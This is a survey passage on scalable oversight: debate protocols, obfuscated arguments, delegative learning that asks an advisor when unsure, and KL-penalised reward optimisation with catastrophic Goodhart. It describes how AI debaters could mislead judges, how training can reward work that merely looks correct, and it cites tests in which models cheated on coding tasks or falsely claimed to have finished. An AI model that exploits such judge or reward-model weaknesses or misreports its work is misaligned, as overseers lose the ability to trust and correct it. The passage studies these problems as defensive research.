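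Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have been sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third, so the debate should end only when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, in this case the one about passports, but if both debaters argue as well as possible, the verdict is the same as it would be for the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go players is better from the final score of a game between them.

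The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Their mathematical argument replaces the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a single system proposes an answer *x*, *H* can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, the class called NP. In a two-step debate, Alice wins if she can find an *x* such that *H* sides with her whatever reply *y* Bob makes, or in symbols:

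∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which best play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

A weak judge can settle a large question, such as how many primes there are up to a million. Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one more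 round.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that *H*'s verdicts are true, so it doesn't cover cases where the judge is wrong. It shows that debate can apply the judge's standards to much larger questions, which is useful only if her standards are good.

A debater might also win with an argument that is persuasive but false. Beth Barnes, who had studied debate at OpenAI, agreed on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that this was a problem, but thought better rules could fix much of it. For example, a debater could question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the exchange. The copy does not know how the argument has since developed, which makes it hard for a liar to keep a consistent story. Barnes also suggested banning some kinds of rhetoric. If the most persuasive arguments work by exploiting quirks of the human mind, she thought developers could respond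 by optimising the debaters only mildly, which would limit search somewhat like a quantilizer does.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a lie may take less of it to tell than to refute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial effort to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They give the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody has time to check every clause for every training example. In outline, one debater sets out the complete reasoning behind the contract, the other points to a step it disputes, and a person checks only that step.

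For a problem that takes *T* steps to solve, the debaters' work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The theorems also cover a judge whose answers vary at random, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes a wrong result less likely.

The protocols use two competing debaters because some theorems about checking a single powerful system do not hold when the check relies on a black box such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-system protocols for computations that rely on such a black box.

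The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that someone must write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far longer than the one an AI system needs. If its length is the cube of the system's version, for instance, an argument that takes the system 1,000 steps takes a person a billion. The alternative is recursive debate. As in the prime-counting example, Alice states only the main subclaims, Bob challenges one of them, and Alice expands only that one.

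### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate requires Bob to know which subclaim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano tried out debate rules with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. They called it the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing the range of possible factors into ten intervals and saying that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. Alice doesn't know either, so even questioning a saved copy of her would not reveal which interval is wrong.

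Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more concerned that people could build similar arguments about ordinary physics problems. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports their answer. With ten such subclaims, the argument for a wrong answer contains five false ones on average, and the opponent may be unable to identify them.

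A flawed argument can look the same to a judge as a sound one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks a random step will find no error 99.9% of the time. The honest opponent can only say there is probably a mistake somewhere, which is also what a dishonest opponent would say about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust debate only for arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that they fail only if many steps are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time can solve only problems in a class called MA, roughly those whose answers have a short proof that a quick, partly random check can verify. Researchers believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE. This restriction matters in practice because experts are often rightly 90% sure of something without being able to write out a justification that a layperson could check step by step.

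### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that each answer is right.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
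4. Alice picks a subclaim to break down next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim that is simple enough to check.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game in which Alice starts with a reward that depends on how much Bob agrees with her answer. In each later round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his probabilities for its parts. Alice gains the difference if she correctly named the direction of his error and loses it if she did not. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with the person's verdict instead.

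Now suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she gains nothing on average. Hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her, because she can't find it either.

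If Alice is honest and Bob is not, she follows his worst estimate down the tree until he either contradicts himself or reaches the person's verdict. The rewards grow each round, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

For this to work, Alice needs an argument that is not too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, since a 10% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Bob could then discredit a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about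 each subclaim.

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. If Alice knows the right answer but has only fragile arguments for it, she loses. The protocol is cautious in that it rejects some true claims but does not need stability to defeat false ones. It would reject many mathematical proofs, because every step in them matters, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer.

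Prover-estimator debate answers the obfuscation problem in theory, under conditions that may be hard to meet. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good. The guarantees hold on average over questions, so some individual verdicts may still be wrong. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

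### When the judge is systematically wrong

Even in prover-estimator debate, the last step depends on a person judging correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work and point to a 2025 proposal by Irving.

Irving assumes that the human judge, *H*, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. An ideal review procedure would ask *H* a vast number of questions and combine the answers, and debate is a way to find out what this procedure would conclude with much less work. Suppose the procedure would be safe if *H* made no errors, or only random ones. It must then be protected from systematic errors.

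His protocol gives one debater a limited power to overrule the judge. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the outcome of the debate depends on a question in this set, Bob supplies the answer in place of *H*.

This could work because, when Alice's claim is false but *H*'s errors favour it, Bob can choose exactly the questions on which *H* is wrong and give the right answers. The debate then runs as if *H* made no errors, and Alice loses. When her claim is true, Bob can use the same power to obstruct her. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. At the water works, she could not defend a higher chlorine dose just by getting the operator to agree that the pump is accurate, because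 Bob could overrule that one judgment. She would need enough independent support that Bob could not overrule it all.

Bob can't write out his set of questions because it would be far too long. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to overrule each question, resetting it every time. Testing the copy on questions drawn from μ would show whether it overrules too often. The copy would need to have worked out its strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Irving expected a meaningful result to still hold for debaters with limited computing power, but he was not confident.

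### Which questions the error rate covers

The protocol needs a specific μ, and the obvious choices are the natural distribution of questions and the one that debate training induces. People's track records come from the natural distribution. If the judge's error rate there is ε, and debaters raise any question at most *C* times as often as it comes up naturally, then the judge's error rate in debates is at most *C*ε. Quantilizers rely on the same inequality, and a quantilizer with filter *q* enforces such a limit, with *C* = 1/*q*. Debate training enforces no limit on *C*, and a debater that benefits from the judge's errors has a reason to increase it.

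Measuring ε on the induced distribution removes this gap, but developers then have to show that people are reliable on its questions, which may be very strange and will change as training continues.

Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could measure ε. Irving suggested more expert teams. He also said developers could set ε by competitiveness, raising it until the system stopped making progress on the task and then lowering it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the system can guard against while still making progress, and people's actual error rate could be higher.

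Dai also asked which questions have arguments that would survive Bob's power to overrule the judge, and offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, the judge can answer such questions about any program, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overrule the judge's answers to all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the judge.

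Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and noted that it assumes Bob picks his set after seeing the question. In Irving's version with a saved copy, the question comes first, so the difficulty seems quite general. If debates cover 10,000 equally common topics with no questions in common, each topic accounts for 0.01% of the questions, and an allowance of 1% lets Bob overrule everything in the current debate. If he had to choose before he knew the topic, he could block only about 1% of debates this way. He could still choose the questions on which *H* is wrong, since these do not depend on the topic. Requiring him to choose first therefore looks like an improvement, though he might do better by blocking true claims than by correcting the judge.

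### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues apply the concern about selection to AI safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems researches the safety of the next, with people reviewing the work. The research would estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning not pursuing a hidden objective. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much we can learn about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small one.

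Training on reviewers' approval would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose a typical human report contains ten mistakes and reviewers find nine. A system trained to avoid those nine would write reports with one mistake each, and reviewers would miss it. The reports would be better than human ones, but a clean review would no longer be evidence that a report was correct.

For the reports to become worse than human work, training would also have to encourage new mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen, because training on feedback rewards work for appearing correct. They also expect AI systems to make some mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not know to look for. They cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of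 samples. These figures are evidence that current systems will pass off bad work as good, but weaker evidence that they will make mistakes nobody can spot, since Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

Reviewers can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. In many fields later work would expose the error, but here people might deploy a dangerous system first.

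Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate solve these problems. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but experts will still disagree about some of them. Debate also usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, whereas assessing safety requires weighing many uncertain and correlated findings. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since Bob can state how the truth of one subclaim depends on another. But the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, which makes it impractical to weigh a hundred related papers at once.

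## Proofs about asking the overseer when unsure

Approval training and debate need human judgment on whatever the system's search finds. In delegation, the system hands a decision to the overseer only when it does not know enough to act by itself. The argument for this design starts from a limit on what any system can learn alone.

### Why no learner can avoid every trap unaided

Kosoy demonstrates the limit with her two-state trap, in which action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step and action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. A second environment is the same except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Before its first move, a learner has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it takes *a* with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no learner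 can be safe in both environments.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem. Some proofs assume an environment without traps. Others divide time into episodes and either put the learner back at the start after each one or measure only how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By the last measure, a learner that has done irreversible damage can still score perfectly, since nothing better is now possible. Kosoy points out that the algorithms behind such proofs eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a spaceship or a surgical operation.

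Avoiding traps therefore requires prior knowledge. People have this knowledge for any task they can already do safely, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Delegation lets the system get this knowledge by asking.

### The delegation rule

In delegative reinforcement learning, the system has one action besides the ordinary ones, written ⊥, which lets the advisor choose the current step. The system begins with a finite list of *N* hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to every action and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. All of them start with equal probability. The system then works as follows:

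1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each step, it checks the action this policy recommends against every hypothesis it still holds. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the system takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities using what happened and, if it delegated, what the advisor did.
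4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the two-state example there are two hypotheses. Suppose the system draws the first, under which it would choose *a*. Under the second, *a* leads to the trap and the advisor would never take it, so the system delegates. The advisor takes *a*, which rules out the second hypothesis. After this single delegation, the system takes *a* by itself.

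The fourth step prevents a very unlikely hypothesis from making the system ask forever. It also creates a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis, but Kosoy shows that this risk is at most η(*N* − 1).

### What a sane advisor has to do

Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if two things hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

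The first condition ensures that any action that passes the check under the true hypothesis is safe, and the second ensures that the best action can pass. The advisor can otherwise be quite bad at the job. If there are ten actions and none is dangerous, an advisor who picks among them at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. A system that always delegated to this advisor would lose much of the available reward, but one that learns which actions are permitted and then chooses among them can do far better than the advisor.

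The bounds depend on the time discount γ, a number slightly below 1. A reward *n* steps away counts γ^*n* times as much as an immediate one, so the system plans over a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10^8 steps gives a regret of about 10^6, or 1% of the reward available, and about 100 delegations. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long increases the number of delegations only tenfold.

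Delegations are rare because each one is informative. In the typical case, the advisor would take the recommended action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis, but never under other hypotheses whose combined probability is at least η. Observing the advisor's action therefore helps tell these hypotheses apart, and provides information at least of order ηε on average. Telling *N* equally likely hypotheses apart takes ln *N* units of information, so the system delegates about ln *N*/(ηε) times on average. Kosoy lets η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), which gives the stated order.

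This limits the probability of a large number of delegations but doesn't set a maximum. The constants also matter a great deal. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an ε of 0.01 and the theorem's one unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound at a horizon of 10^8 steps is larger than the total available reward, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 1% of the available reward would take a horizon of more than 10^16 steps. The system might do much better than its bound in practice, but the figure of 100 delegations illustrates how the number grows and is not a forecast.

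### How the requirement became weaker

The earlier design, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required much more of the advisor. In that design, only the advisor knows the reward, so the system has to infer what is worth doing from the advisor's choices. The advisor's most likely action must therefore be the optimal one.

Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap, action 1 earns nothing, and action 2 earns 1. With a planning horizon of *t* steps, the advisor must prefer action 2 to action 1 by a margin of more than roughly *t*^(−1/3), which is only 0.2% when *t* is 10^8. An advisor with such a slight preference earns about half the possible reward. The system learns which action the advisor favours, keeps taking it, and earns nearly all of the reward. But the advisor's chance of taking action 0 must be below roughly e^(−*t*^(2/3)). At the same horizon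 this is e^(−215,000), so in practice a human advisor must never take action 0.

The number of times this system delegates also grows with the exponent 2/3, reaching about 215,000 at a horizon of 10^8 if we again ignore constants. A commenter explained where the exponent comes from. Suppose the system acts alone whenever its expected loss is below a threshold proportional to *t*^(−1/*x*). Over the whole horizon, its own mistakes then add up to a loss on the order of *t*^(1 − 1/*x*). It delegates on about *t*^(2/*x*) rounds, and each of these adds some loss too, because the advisor is imperfect. The two losses balance when *x* is 3, which makes both exponents 2/3.

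Another reader asked how an advisor who takes every action with some probability could keep anyone out of traps. Kosoy replied that the probability of a trap goes to zero as the horizon grows. The theorem thus describes a series of advisors, each more careful than the last because a longer horizon puts more at stake. A real operator may take more care over an important decision, but only up to a point.

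In the 2017 version, the system observes the reward directly. The advisor no longer has to reveal the best action by choosing it most often, and only needs to avoid catastrophe and sometimes take a near-optimal action. The tradeoff is that the proof covers only environments with finitely many states.

Both versions allow for corrupt states, in which the advisor's input stops being reliable. To stay out of these states, the system relies on an advisor whose own actions would not lead there. It does not learn to recognise manipulation. Kosoy conceded that the 2017 requirement was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe, and she hoped to use AI to prevent catastrophes that people cannot prevent by themselves.

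### A trap taken once in a billion times

The 2019 design requires the advisor's probability of entering a trap to be exactly zero. Michael Cohen, who works on similar designs, asked Kosoy whether anything would limit the system's own probability of entering a trap that the advisor enters with probability 10^−9. Kosoy confirmed that nothing would. The check in the second step depends only on whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is zero, so an action the advisor takes once in a billion times passes. If the drawn hypothesis recommends that action, the system takes it with certainty. A quantilizer would take it with at most 1/*q* times the advisor's probability.

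The waterworks operator is 10,000 times as likely to err as Cohen's advisor. Suppose the assistant thinks a tenfold dose of chlorine might be the best response to a contamination alarm. Under every hypothesis, there is some chance that the operator would give this dose, if only by mistyping a number, so the assistant can give it without asking her.

Kosoy said she could easily extend the result to an advisor whose probability of an unsafe action, δ, is well below ε. Designers would then need to know both δ and ε. Cohen wanted a limit on how much more likely the system is than the advisor to act unsafely, without anyone having to know δ. Kosoy had not worked out whether her design provides such a limit. She thought the difference came from the systems' aims, since Cohen's only has to imitate the advisor, while hers has to do nearly as well as possible.

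One unsafe answer can also make the system permanently reject the true hypothesis. Suppose the assistant refers a situation to the operator and she opens a bypass around the filters, which has a 1% chance of contaminating the supply beyond repair, but this time nothing happens. Every hypothesis in Kosoy's theorem includes a sane advisor, so under the true hypothesis the operator would never have opened the bypass. The assistant therefore rules that hypothesis out. All the remaining hypotheses permit the bypass in that state, so the assistant may open it whenever the state recurs. If it does so 100 times, the chance of contamination is 63%.

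### Copying with queries

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid this problem by taking account of how probable each action is. Their system imitates a demonstrator in a world that never resets. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any of these models gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

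Suppose the operator starts a pump 60% of the time and opens a valve 40% of the time under one model, while under another the figures are 30% and 70%. The system starts the pump with probability 30%, opens the valve with probability 40%, and asks the operator the remaining 30% of the time. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

Suppose the demonstrator would take the trap action with probability 10^−9. If the true model is in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives the action is at most 10^−9, so the system takes it on its own with at most that probability at each step. The demonstrator might also take it when asked, so the risk at each step can at most double, and nobody has to know how likely the trap is. Designers must still choose a number α that determines when the system drops a model from the set. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders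 of magnitude below the initial probability of the true model, which designers can only estimate.

They prove that, apart from a small chance of failure, queries become rare and any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge has a bounded probability with the imitator in charge. They also ran a small simulation of a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The system considered about half a million models of the agent, and a client would quit once the recommendations clearly departed from the pattern the client wanted. About 12,000 of the 32,768 steps would involve a request. Over 20 runs, the system asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. But the true demonstrator was always one of the models considered, so the simulation does not test what happens when that assumption fails.

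A copy also inherits the demonstrator's mediocre choices. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 pessimistic agent, which inspired this method, is designed to pursue reward while keeping risky events unlikely. It does this by giving weight to the worst case among the models it considers plausible.

### Measuring the system against its mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, require only that the system do almost as well as its mentor, whether or not the mentor is safe. In each round, the system sees a situation and either acts or queries the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplying these probabilities across rounds gives the chance of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the system's. For example, if an operator acting as mentor would get through 1,000 commands without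 catastrophe 99% of the time and the assistant would do so 97% of the time, the regret is 0.02.

The system observes only the mentor's answers, never these probabilities, so it needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the system takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between the situations.

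Even with this assumption, they prove that safety is impossible in general. If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, which means the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though its mentor never would.

In the proof, each situation is a point on a line divided into many short sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, and knowing which one is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries. The system never sends a query from at least 29,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. With *L* = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but the system makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 2%.

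The positive result applies when the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are never catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and proportion of rounds with a query both go to zero as *T* grows. It limits the number of mistakes by taking a weighted vote among candidate policies, and it adjusts the weights by querying the mentor at random times. It also asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action, which limits the harm each mistake can do.

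The theorem measures the system against its mentor, so it still holds if the mentor is imperfect, whereas an unsafe answer invalidates Kosoy's theorem. But with such a mentor, low regret may mean very little. Over 10^8 commands, the operator of the water works would cause about 1,000 disasters, so her chance of avoiding all of them is practically zero. An assistant that poisoned the town on the first day would therefore have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues recognise this and think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such person, they suggest that it may be better to avoid the application. Their bounds also limit how fast the system becomes unsafe over shorter periods. That is more useful to the town, but regret is harder to keep low when the system has had less time to learn.

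### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 result compares the system and the mentor on the same sequence of situations and counts only catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends it to systems that also have to earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently change which states are reachable. They run the mentor and the system separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor's first action leads permanently to good states and the system's leads permanently to bad ones, the system's regret grows with every step. They say the reward guarantee in Cohen and Hutter's 2020 work does not capture this, because it leaves out the losses that earlier errors have already caused.

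The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. This algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every permitted way of assigning them. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that track how likely the system is to end up in any given set of states. Because the guarantee holds for all such payoffs, the system must visit much the same states as the mentor would, and so earn nearly the same reward.

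Both regret and queries grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With constants left out, 10^8 steps take about a million queries when *n* is 1, but 43 million when *n* is 10. Kosoy's figure of 100 delegations is much lower, but her system starts with a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, and their system has to query enough of the state space to learn what the mentor does there. They suggest that giving the system recorded data at the start could considerably reduce the number of queries. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a state is. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem, and experiments with help-seeking systems have to test whether trained systems can detect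 them at all.

### The questions that reach the overseer

Suppose the assistant at the water works refers 200 situations to the operator over its lifetime. If she errs disastrously once in 100,000 answers, the chance of at least one disastrous answer is 0.2%, much lower than if she gave every command herself.

But that rate comes from the ordinary running of the works, and the assistant refers only the situations it finds unfamiliar. Some of these will be new to her too, such as a chemical spill upstream during a power cut. If she gives a disastrous answer in 1 of every 100 referred cases, the chance of at least one in 200 referrals is about 87%. On average there would be two, as many as she would cause in 200,000 ordinary commands.

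The proofs do not help show whether an operator is reliable on the strange cases referred to her. An ε-sane advisor is by definition safe in every state, including those no operator has ever faced. Plaut and colleagues let the mentor err, but a mentor who does badly on strange cases lowers the standard the system has to meet. Checking the referred cases directly is difficult because there are so few of them. An operator with an error rate of 1 in 100 would have a 13% chance of getting through all 200 cases without a disaster, so a clean record would be weak evidence that she is better than that.

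### Why should such an advisor exist?

A reader raised this question with Kosoy, arguing that to tell which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand much of the AI's decision-making, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that there was a problem. It might be reasonable to assume that people act sanely when left to themselves, but not when they share control with an AI. Even if the AI behaved exactly as the advisor would, its reasoning would be hidden, so the advisor could not take over a plan halfway through.

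Kosoy's remedy was for the advisor to keep a kind of diary of their reasoning, which the system would treat as part of the environment and learn to keep as well. The reader gave the example of an AI that is building a nuclear reactor and asks for help from someone who does not know how reactors work. If the AI first had to explain the reactor in the diary, this would amount to demanding transparency. Kosoy did not object to that description, but she was interested in how transparency would arise without anyone building it in separately. An advisor would not start on a reactor without reading an explanation of how it works, so a system limited to what the advisor might do would not start on one either.

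The reply is persuasive only if the explanations are honest and the advisor can follow them. In a later exchange, another researcher imagined an AI that builds a complicated gadget which the advisor fails to recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy expected the diary to help here too, since the system could use only explanations that the advisor might have written. She admitted that this was not enough, because the system could still write down all the arguments for a plan and none against it.

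The same researcher asked whether delegation offers any safety beyond what people would get by reviewing every action themselves. Kosoy said the current version more or less makes such a review less work. She hoped a softer version would limit how far the system's policy could depart from the advisor's, much as a quantilizer does. Her later timeline-driven design changes what people have to provide, but a commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* noted that it still needs them to give well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success. To address one-sided explanations in the diary, Kosoy was looking for a solution based on debate, which would make the advisor's safety depend partly on their judgment of arguments.

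## Designs that rely on the overseer in more than one way

Combining two kinds of trust can make a design safer or more fragile. If a disaster has to get past two independent checks that each miss one in 1,000, only one in a million gets through. But if a design works only when two assumptions both hold, and each fails one time in 1,000, the design fails about one time in 500. Most combined designs are partly like the first case and partly like the second.

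### Ratings with a penalty for unusual behaviour

Developers of language models usually begin with a base model, which they have trained to predict text that people wrote. They then train it further on human ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. The aim is to maximise

E[*U*(π)] − β *D*_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base model, *U* is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ:

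*D*_KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The KL divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are the same, and large when *P* often does things that *Q* rarely does. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The score *U* depends on trust in people's judgments, while the penalty depends on trust in their actions, because the base model imitates what people write. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate on ordinary outputs and that the penalty keeps the system producing such outputs.

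*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this objective gives each output *x* a probability proportional to π₀(*x*) exp(*U*(*x*)/β). A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely, but here the factor grows exponentially with the score. Suppose the operator of the water works gives a disastrous command once in 100,000 times, and the reward model gives all her other commands the same, lower score. The assistant gives the disastrous command 0.15% of the time if its score is 5β higher than the others, and 62% of the time if it is 12β higher. A reward model with a limited range restores a cap, because if its highest and lowest scores differ by *R*, no output can become more than e^(*R*/β) times as likely.

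Developers can also set a limit on the divergence itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that this guarantees a small probability of exploiting the reward only when both the limit and the base model's own probability of doing so are small. The limit has to be very small, because even 1 nat would let the assistant raise the chance of a disaster from the operator's 1 in 100,000 to about 12%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.37 can also be as much as 1 nat from its base distribution, but it makes a disaster at most 2.7 times as likely. The results differ because KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use up the whole limit by making one rare action much more likely.

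### Rating errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward model's score into the true value *V* and an error *X*. It shows that much depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose that under the base model, the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A policy could produce errors above 1,000 one time in 1,000, instead of one time in a billion. That would add about 1 or more to the average score while diverging from the base model by only 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million one time in a million would add at least as much with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the error were light-tailed, with a probability that falls as e^(−*x*), the same approach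 would require a divergence of about 1 nat however large the errors are.

So when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. If *V* is also light-tailed, the average true value of these policies is no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

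The name may sound more dangerous than the theorem's result is, since a system that falls back to the base model's average has only lost the benefit of its training. But the damage is limited in this way only if *V* is light-tailed, and an overseer's rare disasters may be too severe for that. At the water works, even a KL limit of 0.01 nats would let the probability of a disastrous command rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 440.

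Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error *X* and the true value *V* are light-tailed and independent, and *V* has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only on mediocre outputs. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error than from an excellent output, so selecting for high scores gains nothing in the end.

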